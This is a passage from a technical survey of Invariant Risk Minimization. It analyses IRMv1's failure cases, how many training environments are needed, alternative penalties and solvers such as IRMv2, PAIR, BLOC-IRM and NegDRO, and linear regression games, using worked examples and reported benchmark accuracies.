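The evidence from neural networks is weaker. When Kamath and colleagues trained on coloured digits at the noise levels from the failing case, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, rather than a higher one. The failure was clearer with a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit set-up. On Huh and Baidya's regression task, IRMv1 trained with the augmented Lagrangian method reached a training risk of 0.23 and a test risk of 0.62, while an oracle had 0.46 on both. Because its training risk was so far below the oracle's, the network must have been using the spurious feature,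 even though the better algorithm had solved the optimisation problem.

### Errors that cancel

For squared error, the penalty depends on one number per environment, the average of f(X)·(f(X) − Y). Exact invariance is much stricter because it requires the average label at each value of the representation to match across environments.

The false predictor outputs 0.956 when X1 and X2 are both +1, and 0.294 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. The average labels in those two cases are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment, and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. So the predictor is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one, and the two errors cancel in the penalty in both environments. They would also cancel in the test environment.

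A final layer that only multiplies by a number cannot fix this. An unrestricted final layer would correct the two output values separately, and since the corrections differ between environments, no single final layer is optimal in both. Exact IRM therefore rejects the false predictor. Using several outputs with a linear final layer doesn't help, because it allows the same predictors as multiplying one output by a number. A non-linear final layer generally loses the convexity that the penalty requires.

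Even exact IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one feature is invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, indexed by a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3, in which 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are both invariant predictors. The first has loss 0.47 everywhere and the second has loss 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second because its loss is lower there. But as θ approaches 1/3, that loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero. The amount of information in X2 varies with θ, even though its relation to the label is invariant in IRM's sense.

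Sampling noise causes another failure. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, linear IRM finds the right predictor from exact moments. When Kamath and colleagues shifted these probabilities by up to 0.005, as a finite sample might, linear IRM returned the zero predictor. The three ellipses described in the previous section always meet at the origin, but with noisy probabilities they rarely share any other point. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates the noise, but past some value of λ its minimiser jumps to zero.

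### Too few environments

The two-bit failure persists no matter how many environments there are. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues study a failure that enough environments can fix, and how many are needed.

Their model starts with a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label generates two groups of hidden features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

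The d_c invariant features z_c have the same mean vector and variance in every environment, while the mean vector μ_e and variance σ_e² of the d_e environmental features z_e depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments and observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is any function that loses no information. The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best classifier that uses z_c alone.

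For linear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues find that if E > d_e and the environments satisfy some non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that meets the IRM constraints with a non-zero classifier ignores z_e. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation uses z_e, meets the constraints exactly, and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. In that case, the global minimum of IRM depends on spurious features.

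IRM can fail this way with only two environments and two environmental features. Let all variances be 1, with means (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 1) in the second. Each feature is informative in one environment and useless in the other, but their sum has mean 1 and variance 2 in both. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 1 in both environments, so the sum looks invariant. In a new environment with means (−1, −1), the sum's correlation with the label is reversed. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would have ruled out the sum, because the coefficient there is 2. In general, a direction in the space of z_e has to satisfy one linear equation per environment to look invariant, and up to d_e independent equations in d_e unknowns always have a solution.

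If the best such direction separates the two labels more clearly than z_c does, and the classes are not too unbalanced, a predictor that uses only spurious features meets the constraints and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor.

The theorem requires d_e + 2 environments, one more than its headline implies. One of its non-degeneracy conditions requires a certain ratio, computed from the means and variances, to differ between at least two environments, but with exactly d_e + 1 environments the ratio is the same in all of them. Suppose there are two environments and one invariant feature, z_c, with mean 1 and variance 1 in both. There is also one environmental feature, z_e, with mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second. Then 3z_c + z_e has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 12 in the second.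 Its best coefficient is 1 in both, and it separates the labels better than z_c alone. So a predictor that uses the environmental feature achieves a lower IRM objective than one that uses only z_c, although E = 2 and d_e = 1. Small changes to the means and variances change the weights in the combination but don't remove the problem.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on data from their model, with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone, and 99.8% using the environmental ones as long as the distribution did not shift. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed badly when the environmental correlations reversed. With more than six, it did far better, though this took careful tuning of λ and the learning rate, since training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution. With exactly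 six environments, some runs still found the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that this happened because the false solution is then a single point, which the optimiser has trouble finding.

The proof that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point holds for any number of environments E. With too few environments, the predictor is still stationary but is not the global minimum, so an algorithm that solves the problem perfectly will not return it.

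A different algorithm can succeed with far fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of the model in which both ERM and IRM fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to d_e. Its algorithm, which matches feature distributions across environments, needs only on the order of log d_e environments.

### Non-linear representations

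Counting equations no longer helps when the representation is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant on nearly all the training data but behaves like ERM on other inputs.

Set the environmental variances to 1, and draw a ball around μ_e and another around −μ_e for each training environment, with radius √(εd_e) for some ε above 1. In high dimensions nearly all of a Gaussian's mass lies within such a ball. When z_e falls inside one of the balls, the representation outputs z_c and sets the rest to zero. When it falls outside, the representation outputs everything. The final layer is the one ERM would choose. On the training data, this predictor differs from the optimal invariant predictor on a fraction of inputs no larger than

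p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For d_e = 100 and ε = 2, that is about four inputs in a million. On the rare inputs outside the balls, the predictor has the lower risk of ERM, so its saving in risk is roughly proportional to p. Its penalty is of order p², up to a factor that grows with d_e and the size of the means. With a fixed λ, the false predictor will therefore often have the lower objective once d_e is large. Distinguishing the two predictors from samples would take a number of examples exponential in d_e.

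In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input lands outside the balls, so the predictor matches ERM on nearly all of them. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks quickly toward zero as the distance grows. The required distance is of order √d_e, which is about the typical distance between random means.

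The exact constraints would exclude this predictor, because its penalty is small but not zero. The same problem occurs in much simpler cases. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* relaxes the constraint to a squared gradient of at most ε, and shows that a spurious representation can satisfy the relaxed constraint if the training environments are very similar and its ERM loss is low enough. If the two environments in Example A had s = 14 and s = 16 instead of 10 and 20, the pooled solution would still be (1/16, 15/16), but its penalty in each environment would fall from 0.34 to 0.014, so any tolerance above 0.014 would accept it.

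### Small eigenvalues and a different penalty

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace these misleadingly small penalties to the *Gram matrix* of the representation, G_e = E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]. For squared error, a final layer w has a risk of exactly

(w − w_e)ᵀG_e(w − w_e)

above that of the best final layer w_e. This excess is what one would like to penalise. The normal-equation penalty behind IRMv1 is ‖G_e(w − w_e)‖² instead, which contains an extra factor of G_e. It therefore lies between the smallest eigenvalue of G_e times the excess risk and the largest eigenvalue times the excess risk. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the penalty can be tiny while the final layer is far from optimal.

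For the representation (X1, cX2) from the previous section, with s = 10, c = 0.01 and w = (1, 0), the normal-equation penalty is c²s² = 0.01. The excess risk is 9.09, because a final layer that uses X2 could cut the risk from 10 to 0.91. The ratio of penalty to excess risk is 0.0011, almost exactly the smallest eigenvalue of G_e. G_e also has tiny eigenvalues in the non-linear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the environmental outputs are nearly always zero. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the ratio of G_e's largest to smallest eigenvalue in this construction grows at least like 1/p.

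The proposed IRMv2 objective penalises the excess risk itself and uses the final layer that is best on the pooled data. A second proposal, IRMv1A, keeps the IRMv1 penalty but divides it by the smallest eigenvalue plus a constant.

IRMv2 measures the departure from invariance more faithfully, but it is not obviously easier to minimise. In the example, the excess risk of w = (1, 0) is 9.09 for every non-zero c and drops to zero at c = 0. Refitting w on the pooled data changes the value but not the pattern, because a final layer can undo any rescaling of a feature. The gradient with respect to c is therefore zero at every non-zero c, so gradient descent cannot move c towards 0, whereas the old penalty, c²s², decreases as c approaches 0.

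The new penalty does not fix the two-bit failure either. Whenever G_e is invertible, both penalties are zero for exactly the same pairs of representation and final layer, so the false predictor still has zero penalty. The failure also affects a theorem in the same paper, which states that more than d_e environments suffice under squared loss. Squared error depends only on second moments, and Gaussian features with the same moments as the two-bit data satisfy the theorem's stated conditions. Two environments should then be enough for the one spurious feature, yet (0.63, 0.33) remains invariant. The proof also needs to assume that a matrix built from the second moments varies between environments.

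Experimental results were mixed. On one of Aubin and colleagues' classification problems, IRMv2 reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.35 in one environment and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another, but did not reduce it in the third. On the other problem, IRMv2 had an error of about 0.47, compared with 0.22 for IRMv1. Average accuracy across four image data sets was 77.0% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv2 and 75.4% for IRMv1.

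### When the exact solution is right

The best case for IRM as an objective is the theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu. They split the input into X1 and X2 and consider every possible environment in which the distribution of Y given X1 stays the same. X2 may relate to the label in any way at all. They call a representation invariant if the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X), and not only its average, is the same across environments. For squared error, an exact solution of the bilevel problem then minimises the worst-case risk over all these environments under four conditions:

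1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all values of X1.
3. The representation has enough dimensions to carry X1.
4. The density of Y given X1 is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, the fourth condition changes: at least two labels must be possible at every value of X1.

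The proof first shows that the average of Y given X1 is the best predictor in the worst case. For any environment, there is another with the same X1 and Y in which X2 is pure noise, and no predictor can beat that average there. The proof then shows that an invariant representation can depend only on X1. If it also depended on X2, there would be two environments in which X2 encodes the label in opposite ways, and the distribution of Y given Φ(X) would differ between them. IRM therefore minimises the training risk over functions of X1, and the second condition ensures that the training data determine this minimiser everywhere.

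The theorem does not cover Example A because the noise in Y given X1 has a different variance in each environment. Example B satisfies the last three conditions, which are mild.

The first condition matters most. The false solutions that Rosenfeld and colleagues find with too few environments are invariant in training but not elsewhere, and the same is true of 0.3·X2 in Kamath and colleagues' example once X2 may vary freely. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that the condition does not hold in general, and that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their setting. Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for narrower families. If the features and label take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters (smooth enough that their values on a small region determine them everywhere), then almost any two environments are enough to determine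 all the exact invariances of the family. For linear IRM, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

The theorem also does not provide a way to compute the exact solution. In particular, it does not support IRMv1, whose penalty tests a much weaker property than the proof requires.

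## Better training methods for the non-convex objective

Even when the global minimiser is the right predictor, training still has to reach it. The easiest thing to change is the starting point. People usually train a network with plain ERM first, then switch on the IRMv1 penalty at full strength.

### The starting point

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how much this warm-up matters on Colored MNIST. In this dataset, the label matches the digit's class 75% of the time. It matches the colour 80% or 90% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. They tried nine methods, each with five penalty strengths and after 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data) of ERM. From a random start, all nine methods failed at every penalty strength. ERM pre-training helped, but the results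 varied erratically with its length, and too much pre-training could cut accuracy by more than 20%.

The table gives some of their test accuracies, in per cent. V-REx penalises the variance of the risks across environments. A network given no colour information reached 72.1%.

| Method | Random start | ERM start | Rich features | Rich features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
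| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou chose the settings using test accuracy. A practitioner has no test environment and would have to guess the length of the warm-up.

Random initialization fails because small weights give predictions close to zero, where the penalties are low. For IRMv1, this is the trap at the origin. V-REx has a similar problem because the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment if the mean square of the labels is the same in each.

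In Examples A and B, ERM pre-training avoids the trap. In Example B with λ = 100, the ERM solution, (2/3, 1/3), is near the floor of a curved, low-penalty valley joining (0, 0) to (1, 0), on the side that slopes down towards (1, 0). Descent from there with small steps ends at the global minimum, (0.99, 0.02). In Example A with λ = 10,000, descent from the ERM solution also reaches the global minimum, (0.98, 0.12), but slowly because the steps have to be tiny. Near that minimum, the curvature across the valley is tens of thousands of times the curvature along it.

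On other data, a ridge of higher penalty separates the ERM solution from the invariant one. In the two-bit problem with 10% label noise and training values of β = 0.1 and 0.3, the ERM solution, (0.67, 0.28), is close to the false predictor, (0.63, 0.33), and both are across the ridge from the invariant solution, (0.80, 0). Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou plotted the penalties of three methods for this case and found that the penalty often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one.

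They also ran the opposite experiment, starting six methods from a network that already used only the digit's shape. Even with the largest penalty strength in their search range, training drifted from this solution towards colour. They suggest that the constraints may have false solutions or that the penalties may be too weak. For squared error, the two-bit version of this problem has no false solutions at 25% label noise, which favours the second explanation.

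The IRMv1 formula also implies that gradient descent can drift away from a perfectly invariant predictor. The penalty is zero there, and because it is a sum of squares, its gradient is zero too. The first step therefore depends only on the risk, however large λ is. In Example A, the correct predictor is (1, 0), where the total risk has a slope of −60 in the direction of X2. Descent from there increases the weight on X2 until the gradients of the risk and the λ-weighted penalty cancel. With λ = 10,000, this happens at (0.98, 0.12).

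Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou propose giving the network a wide choice of features before any invariance training. Their algorithm first trains an ordinary model and splits the data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong. A second model then minimises the larger of the losses on the two groups, so it can't rely on the first model's features alone. The algorithm can repeat this for further rounds. Finally, one network learns to reproduce the predictions of all these models, using a separate linear final layer for each, which forces its representation to contain all their features. IRMv1 did best when this representation was frozen and only the final layer could change.

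They also tested the method on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals. When they chose settings using data from the training hospitals, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 68.6% after ERM pre-training and 78.0% on the frozen rich features. But plain ERM reached 78.2% on the same frozen features, so the gain came from the features, not the penalty. The penalty did matter on Colored MNIST, as the last column of the table shows. There is no guarantee in either case, because the IRMv1 penalty remains non-convex even with a frozen representation and a linear final layer.

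### Risk and invariance as conflicting goals

Even with a good initialisation, training still requires choosing the penalty weight λ. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats risk and penalty as separate goals instead of adding them with a fixed weight. A predictor is *Pareto optimal* if no other predictor is at least as good on every goal and better on one. The *Pareto front* is the set of goal values that such predictors achieve. If part of the front is non-convex, minimising a weighted sum cannot find the predictors there, whatever the weights.

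Sometimes the right predictor isn't on the Pareto front. In the two-bit failure case, the false predictor and the right one both have zero IRMv1 penalty, but the false one has lower risk, so it beats the right one under any balance of the two goals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues fix this by adding the V-REx variance as a third goal, a combination they call IRMX. They prove that in the two-bit family, for every level of label noise, the predictors that are invariant under IRMX are exactly those that satisfy the original IRM constraints.

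The reason is easy to check for squared error. When the IRMv1 penalty is zero, vᵀΣ_e v = vᵀu_e, so the risk simplifies to

R_e(v) = 1 − vᵀu_e = 1 − a·v1 − b_e·v2.

Since b_e differs between environments, the risks can be equal only if v2 = 0. That rules out both false predictors.

PAIR, the method for balancing the three goals, first trains with ERM. The user then assigns a preference to each goal, and an existing multi-objective solver looks for a Pareto optimal point where each goal's value times its preference is the same. At each step, the solver reweights the goals' gradients to move towards this balance. Chen, Zhou and colleagues mostly used preferences of 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. For a risk of 0.5, this sets targets of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the penalty and 5 × 10⁻¹³ for the variance. These preferences prioritize invariance by a very wide margin,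 but the gradient weights adapt during training.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Failure-case version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Trained without colour | 72.2 | 86.5 |

These are test accuracies in per cent. PAIR does better than the same three goals with fixed weights, so the solver helps. But V-REx alone reaches 82.9% in the failure case, so most of the improvement over IRMv1 there comes from the variance term. On six data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods, 2.17, against 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1. ERM beat PAIR on two of the six.

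Chen, Zhou and colleagues also use the preferences to choose between trained models. On a version of Colored MNIST, this raised IRMv1's accuracy in its worst environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still below the 50% that guessing would give.

PAIR's main theorem guarantees that, with enough training examples, the method returns an approximation of the desired predictor, provided that the set of candidate predictors is finite and the losses are bounded. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The theorem includes no step size, starting point or number of iterations, so it controls sampling error but does not guarantee global convergence.

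The multi-objective view doesn't remove the bad stationary points either. With several objectives, a point is stationary if some weighted average of their gradients is zero. The zero predictor always qualifies because the gradient of the IRMv1 penalty is zero there. In Example B, however, it is not Pareto optimal, because (1, 0) has the same penalty but lower risk (2 against 5) and lower variance (0 against 0.25). PAIR's ERM phase makes training less likely to end at the zero predictor but doesn't rule it out.

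The variance term also brings an assumption about the data. In Example B, the second environment's risk minus the first's is

R_2(v) − R_1(v) = (v1 + v2 − 1)² + 2v2²,

which is zero only at (1, 0), the right answer. In Example A, the same difference is

R_2(v) − R_1(v) = 10[(v1 + v2 − 1)² + (v2 − 1)²],

which is zero only at (0, 1). This predictor uses nothing but the spurious feature. Its error is the noise in X2, which has variance 1 in both environments, whereas the error of (1, 0) has variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. So the third goal fixes the two-bit failure, but on Example A it pulls training towards the worst possible feature.

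### Training the final layers too

IRMv1 avoids the bilevel problem by fixing the final layer at 1. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) returns to the bilevel form after re-examining how people train and test existing methods.

Earlier experiments on Colored MNIST computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images. Using about 1,000 images per step raised the average accuracy of seven IRM methods from 67.0% to 68.4%, and that of IRMv1 alone from 67.1% to 68.3%. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training helped less, with averages between 67.3% and 67.6%. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain to randomness in the gradients, which can help training escape a poor local minimum.

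That is plausible, but the runs also differed in other ways. The full-batch runs made one update per epoch for 500 epochs, while the small-batch runs made thousands of updates over 200 epochs. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also tuned the settings for small batches but kept the original ones for full batches. Part of the gain may come from more updates and better tuning.

Their second finding comes from testing in 19 environments, with β, the probability that colour disagrees with the label, ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. The standard test uses only β = 0.9. There, the game version of IRM that Ahuja and colleagues proposed beats IRMv1, but below β = 0.4 IRMv1 does better. With full-batch training, the game version's accuracy varied by 8.8 percentage points across the 19 environments, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. A truly invariant predictor's accuracy should show almost no variation, so a good score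 in one reversed environment is weak evidence of invariance.

Their own method, BLOC-IRM, gives each environment its own copy of the final layer and repeats three steps:

1. Each environment's final layer takes one gradient step to lower the risk in that environment.
2. The average of these layers replaces all of them.
3. The representation takes a gradient step to lower the total risk plus a penalty, which is the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the shared final layer.

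The penalty is necessary because an average of several optimal layers need not be optimal in any environment. With it, BLOC-IRM reached an average accuracy of 69.5% on Colored MNIST, against 68.8% for the best earlier method. Replacing this penalty with the variance of the risks lowered accuracy to 62.7%. The differences were small on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where BLOC-IRM scored 70.3%, ERM 70.0% and IRMv1 68.9%.

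The evidence for BLOC-IRM is experimental, and no theorem shows that training reaches a global minimum or even a stationary point. The objective also lets the final layer change again, which reopens the rescaling loophole that IRMv1 closes by fixing that layer at 1. In Example A, if each environment's final layer solves its least-squares problem exactly, averaging these layers gives the predictor (0.07, 0.93), whose total risk is about 1.9. Shrinking the representation then brings the objective arbitrarily close to 1.9 at any penalty strength. The invariant predictor has an objective of 30, so perfect optimization would not produce it.

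The published algorithm takes only one step per round on the final layers, so it may never find this loophole. In that case, its good results depend on solving the stated bilevel problem only approximately.

### Which penalties can remove a shortcut?

*Distribution extrapolation* changes the penalty instead of the solver. IRMv1 averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it, whereas *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* squares the derivative for each example before averaging. This makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so combinations of the training environments with some negative weights can simulate environments more extreme than any in the data. One version penalises the worst such combination, and another adds the variance of the penalty across environments. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier IRM variants on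 synthetic data and four image data sets.

With noisy labels and squared error, though, the new penalty equals 4E_e[f(X)²(f(X) − Y)²], which is positive even for an invariant predictor. In Example B it is 4 and 8 at (1, 0), but 0 for the zero predictor. The global minimum therefore moves to zero as λ grows, and a better optimiser would only reach it faster.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask more generally how strengthening a penalty affects a shortcut (a spurious feature the model has learnt). They borrow from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. Near that temperature the magnetisation is small, so the lowest-order terms in an expansion of the energy determine the magnet's behaviour. A well-suppressed shortcut likewise has a small coefficient, so the lowest-order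 terms of the objective should determine whether the shortcut disappears.

In their main model, a feature has the coefficient β = wθ, the product of two trained weights, as in a very small two-layer network. The objective is a constant plus

−a·wθ + ½(q + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

Here a = E[XY] measures how well the feature predicts the label, q is the curvature of the loss, and μ > 0 is the strength of ordinary weight decay. The number γ ≥ 0 measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. The penalties of degree two and four in the weights have strengths λ₂ and λ₄.

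To find the minimum, fix the product β and choose w and θ to make the two weight terms as small as possible. Their smallest total is √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))·|β|. Minimising what remains over β gives

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (q + λ₄γ).

The coefficient reaches exactly zero once λ₂ reaches the critical strength

λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ.

The strength λ₄ appears only in the denominator, so increasing it shrinks the coefficient but never removes it.

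When μ = 0.1 and q = 1, a shortcut with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 has a critical strength of (2.5 − 0.1)/0.6 = 4. A stable feature with a = 0.4 and γ = 0.06 has a critical strength of (1.6 − 0.1)/0.06 = 25. Any λ₂ from 4 up to 25 therefore removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, even though the shortcut is the better predictor.

| Penalty | Shortcut's coefficient | Stable feature's coefficient |
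|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| λ₂ = 4 | 0 | 0.22 |
| λ₂ = 25 | 0 | 0 |
| λ₄ = 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| λ₄ = 25 | 0.025 | 0.12 |

Wang, He and Cui classify existing methods by their lowest-order terms. IRMv1 has a leading term of degree four, followed by a negative term of degree six and a positive one of degree eight. They predict that it shrinks shortcuts without eliminating them at moderate strengths, and that it may behave non-monotonically and drop sharply at large ones. The degrees follow from the penalty for a single feature,

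4(qβ² − aβ)² = 4a²β² − 8aq·β³ + 4q²β⁴,

because β is itself a product of two weights. The prediction agrees with Examples A and B, where the global minimum keeps some weight on X2 at every finite λ.

The expansion also shows why the trap at zero affects good features. The leading term, 4a²β², depends on how predictive the feature is and not on γ, so near zero IRMv1 penalises a stable feature as much as an equally predictive shortcut.

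In experiments with the two-weight model and with ReLU networks, the paths mostly had the predicted shapes, including non-monotonic ones for IRMv1. The theory describes equilibria, the states where training can settle, and how fast training returns to them after a small disturbance. It does not show that training from a given start reaches the desired equilibrium. It also assumes γ is known, and Wang, He and Cui point out that a finite set of environments does not determine γ without further assumptions.

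### A non-convex objective with a guarantee

Convexity is not the only route to a global guarantee. One alternative is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

½‖∇F(v)‖² ≥ c·(F(v) − F*)

for some c > 0 and every v, where F* is the lowest value of F. Wherever the gradient is zero, F must then equal F*, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Xiao and Chen, whose example of a bad local minimum appeared in the first section, use conditions of this kind to prove global convergence for two particular bilevel problems after turning the constraints into penalties. IRMv1 can't satisfy such a condition in general. At its bad local minimum in Example B, the left side is zero and the right side is positive.

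The strongest result for invariant learning itself comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*. They want to find the direct causes of Y and their coefficients without testing every subset of features, which in their experiments took earlier methods more than half an hour with 25 features. Their method, NegDRO, minimises the largest weighted sum of the environment risks, where the weights add up to 1 but each may be as low as −κ. With m environments this is the same as minimising

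max R_e(v) + κm·(max R_e(v) − average R_e(v)),

with the maximum and the average taken over the environments. A larger κ puts more pressure on the risks to be equal. The negative weights can make the objective non-convex, because a convex function times a negative number is concave.

The guarantee needs assumptions about how the data arise:

- The features and label follow a linear causal model without cycles, the same in every environment.
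- Environments differ only through random shifts added to the features. Nothing shifts the label directly, and its noise has the same variance everywhere.
- Some weighted average of the environments has stronger shifts, in every direction of feature space, than some weighted average of other environments.

The features and the label can have hidden common causes. Two environments can be enough, however many features there are. The third assumption fails if, for example, three environments each shift a different one of three features by the same amount. Several predictors then each have equal risk across all the environments.

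Under these assumptions, Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that any point with a small gradient is close to the causal coefficients, provided κ is large. They first prove this for a slightly smoothed objective and then treat the original. They also show that a standard gradient method converges to the causal coefficients, and they give convergence rates in terms of the number of steps and examples.

The core of the argument is short if we ignore the smoothing. Let z be the distance from the causal coefficients, after an invertible linear change of coordinates. The risk in environment e is then

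σ² + 2hᵀz + zᵀ(H + Δ_e)z,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, and only Δ_e, the second-moment matrix of the shifts, depends on the environment. At a stationary point, the derivative in the direction of z is zero, which makes the objective equal to σ² + hᵀz. But the objective is a maximum over all allowed weights. By the third assumption, some choice of weights gives a value of at least σ² + 2hᵀz + ρ(1 + κm)‖z‖², for some ρ > 0. Comparing the two gives

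‖z‖ ≤ ‖h‖ / (ρ(1 + κm)).

So every stationary point, and not just the global minimum, approaches the causal coefficients as κ grows.

Example B satisfies all three assumptions. The second environment always has the larger risk there, so the objective is R_2 + κ(R_2 − R_1), which is

R_2(v) + κ[(v1 + v2 − 1)² + 2v2²].

This is a convex quadratic. Its minimum is at v2 = 1/(4 + 2κ) and v1 = 1 − v2, or about (0.995, 0.005) at κ = 100. With exact moments and only two environments, the assumptions always make NegDRO convex, because one environment must dominate the other. With three environments, it can be non-convex. In one case Wang, Hu and colleagues describe, the shifts have variances (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1). Where the first environment has the largest risk, the other two have weights of −κ and contribute curvature proportional to −4κ in the third direction. The theorem still applies,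 because the average of the first two environments dominates the third.

Example B meets all of these assumptions, yet IRMv1 still has a bad local minimum there at λ = 100. The proof doesn't apply to IRMv1 because it requires an objective built from quadratics that share a linear term around the causal coefficients. The IRMv1 penalty is quartic, and it is zero at the origin for any data.

Example A breaks the second assumption, because the label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. NegDRO is convex on this example too, so gradient descent reaches its global minimum from any start. The minimum is at v1 = 1/(21 + 10κ) and v2 = 1 − v1, so the predictor relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, and (v1, v2) approaches (0, 1) as κ grows.

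## Regression games: convergence through repeated least squares

NegDRO keeps a single objective and assumes enough about the data to make all its stationary points good. A game replaces that objective with a separate risk for each environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own final layer. Predictions in every environment use the average of all these layers, and training adjusts one layer at a time to lower its environment's risk while the others stay fixed. A later linear version uses the sum instead of the average, which only changes the scale.

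A set of layers is a *Nash equilibrium* if no environment can lower its risk by changing its own layer alone. Suppose the sum of any two allowed layers, and any multiple of one, is also allowed, as is true of linear functions. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria then give exactly the invariant predictors. Whatever the other layers are, an environment can choose its own to make the sum any allowed layer. A set of layers is therefore an equilibrium exactly when their sum is optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint.

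In Example A, if the representation keeps only X1, each layer is a single number, and any two numbers that add up to 1 are an equilibrium. But finding that representation still requires an outer search, which is as non-convex as before. One version of the algorithm avoids this search by leaving the features unchanged. The theorem offered to support it covers only invertible representations, which cannot discard X2.

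The algorithm also has no convergence guarantee, and in practice it oscillates. On coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the plot. On Colored MNIST, the version with fixed features had a test accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 62.8% for IRMv1, whose results varied much more between runs.

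### Why the linear game needs a bound

In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues study the linear case with two environments and no representation to learn. Let p_1 and p_2 be the two environments' predictors, so that the risk in environment e is R_e(p_1 + p_2). Each risk is convex, so environment e cannot improve exactly when its gradient is zero:

Σ_e(p_1 + p_2) = u_e, or p_1 + p_2 = v_e,

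where v_e is the least-squares solution in environment e. An equilibrium has to satisfy this for both environments. If their least-squares solutions differ, one sum would have to equal two different vectors, so the game has no equilibrium.

The best responses then never converge. Environment 1 sets the sum to its own least-squares solution, then environment 2 sets it to its own. The sum alternates between these two solutions, while p_1 and p_2 grow without limit in opposite directions.

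The remedy is to keep every coefficient of p_1 and p_2 between −w_sup and w_sup. Each environment's choice now lies in a closed, bounded and convex set, and its risk is convex in that choice. This makes the game a *concave game*, so called because each player maximises a concave payoff, here minus the risk. Gerard Debreu proved in 1952 that such games always have an equilibrium.

### The equilibrium, one feature at a time

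To find the equilibrium, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the features have mean zero, that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, and that w_sup is at least as large as every least-squares coefficient. They also need a much stronger condition: any feature whose coefficient differs between the environments must be uncorrelated with all other features. The risk then splits into separate terms. For a feature with variance σ_e² and least-squares coefficient c_e in environment e, the term is

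σ_e²(t − c_e)²,

where t is the sum of the two players' weights on that feature. The best response of environment e brings t as close to c_e as the bound allows.

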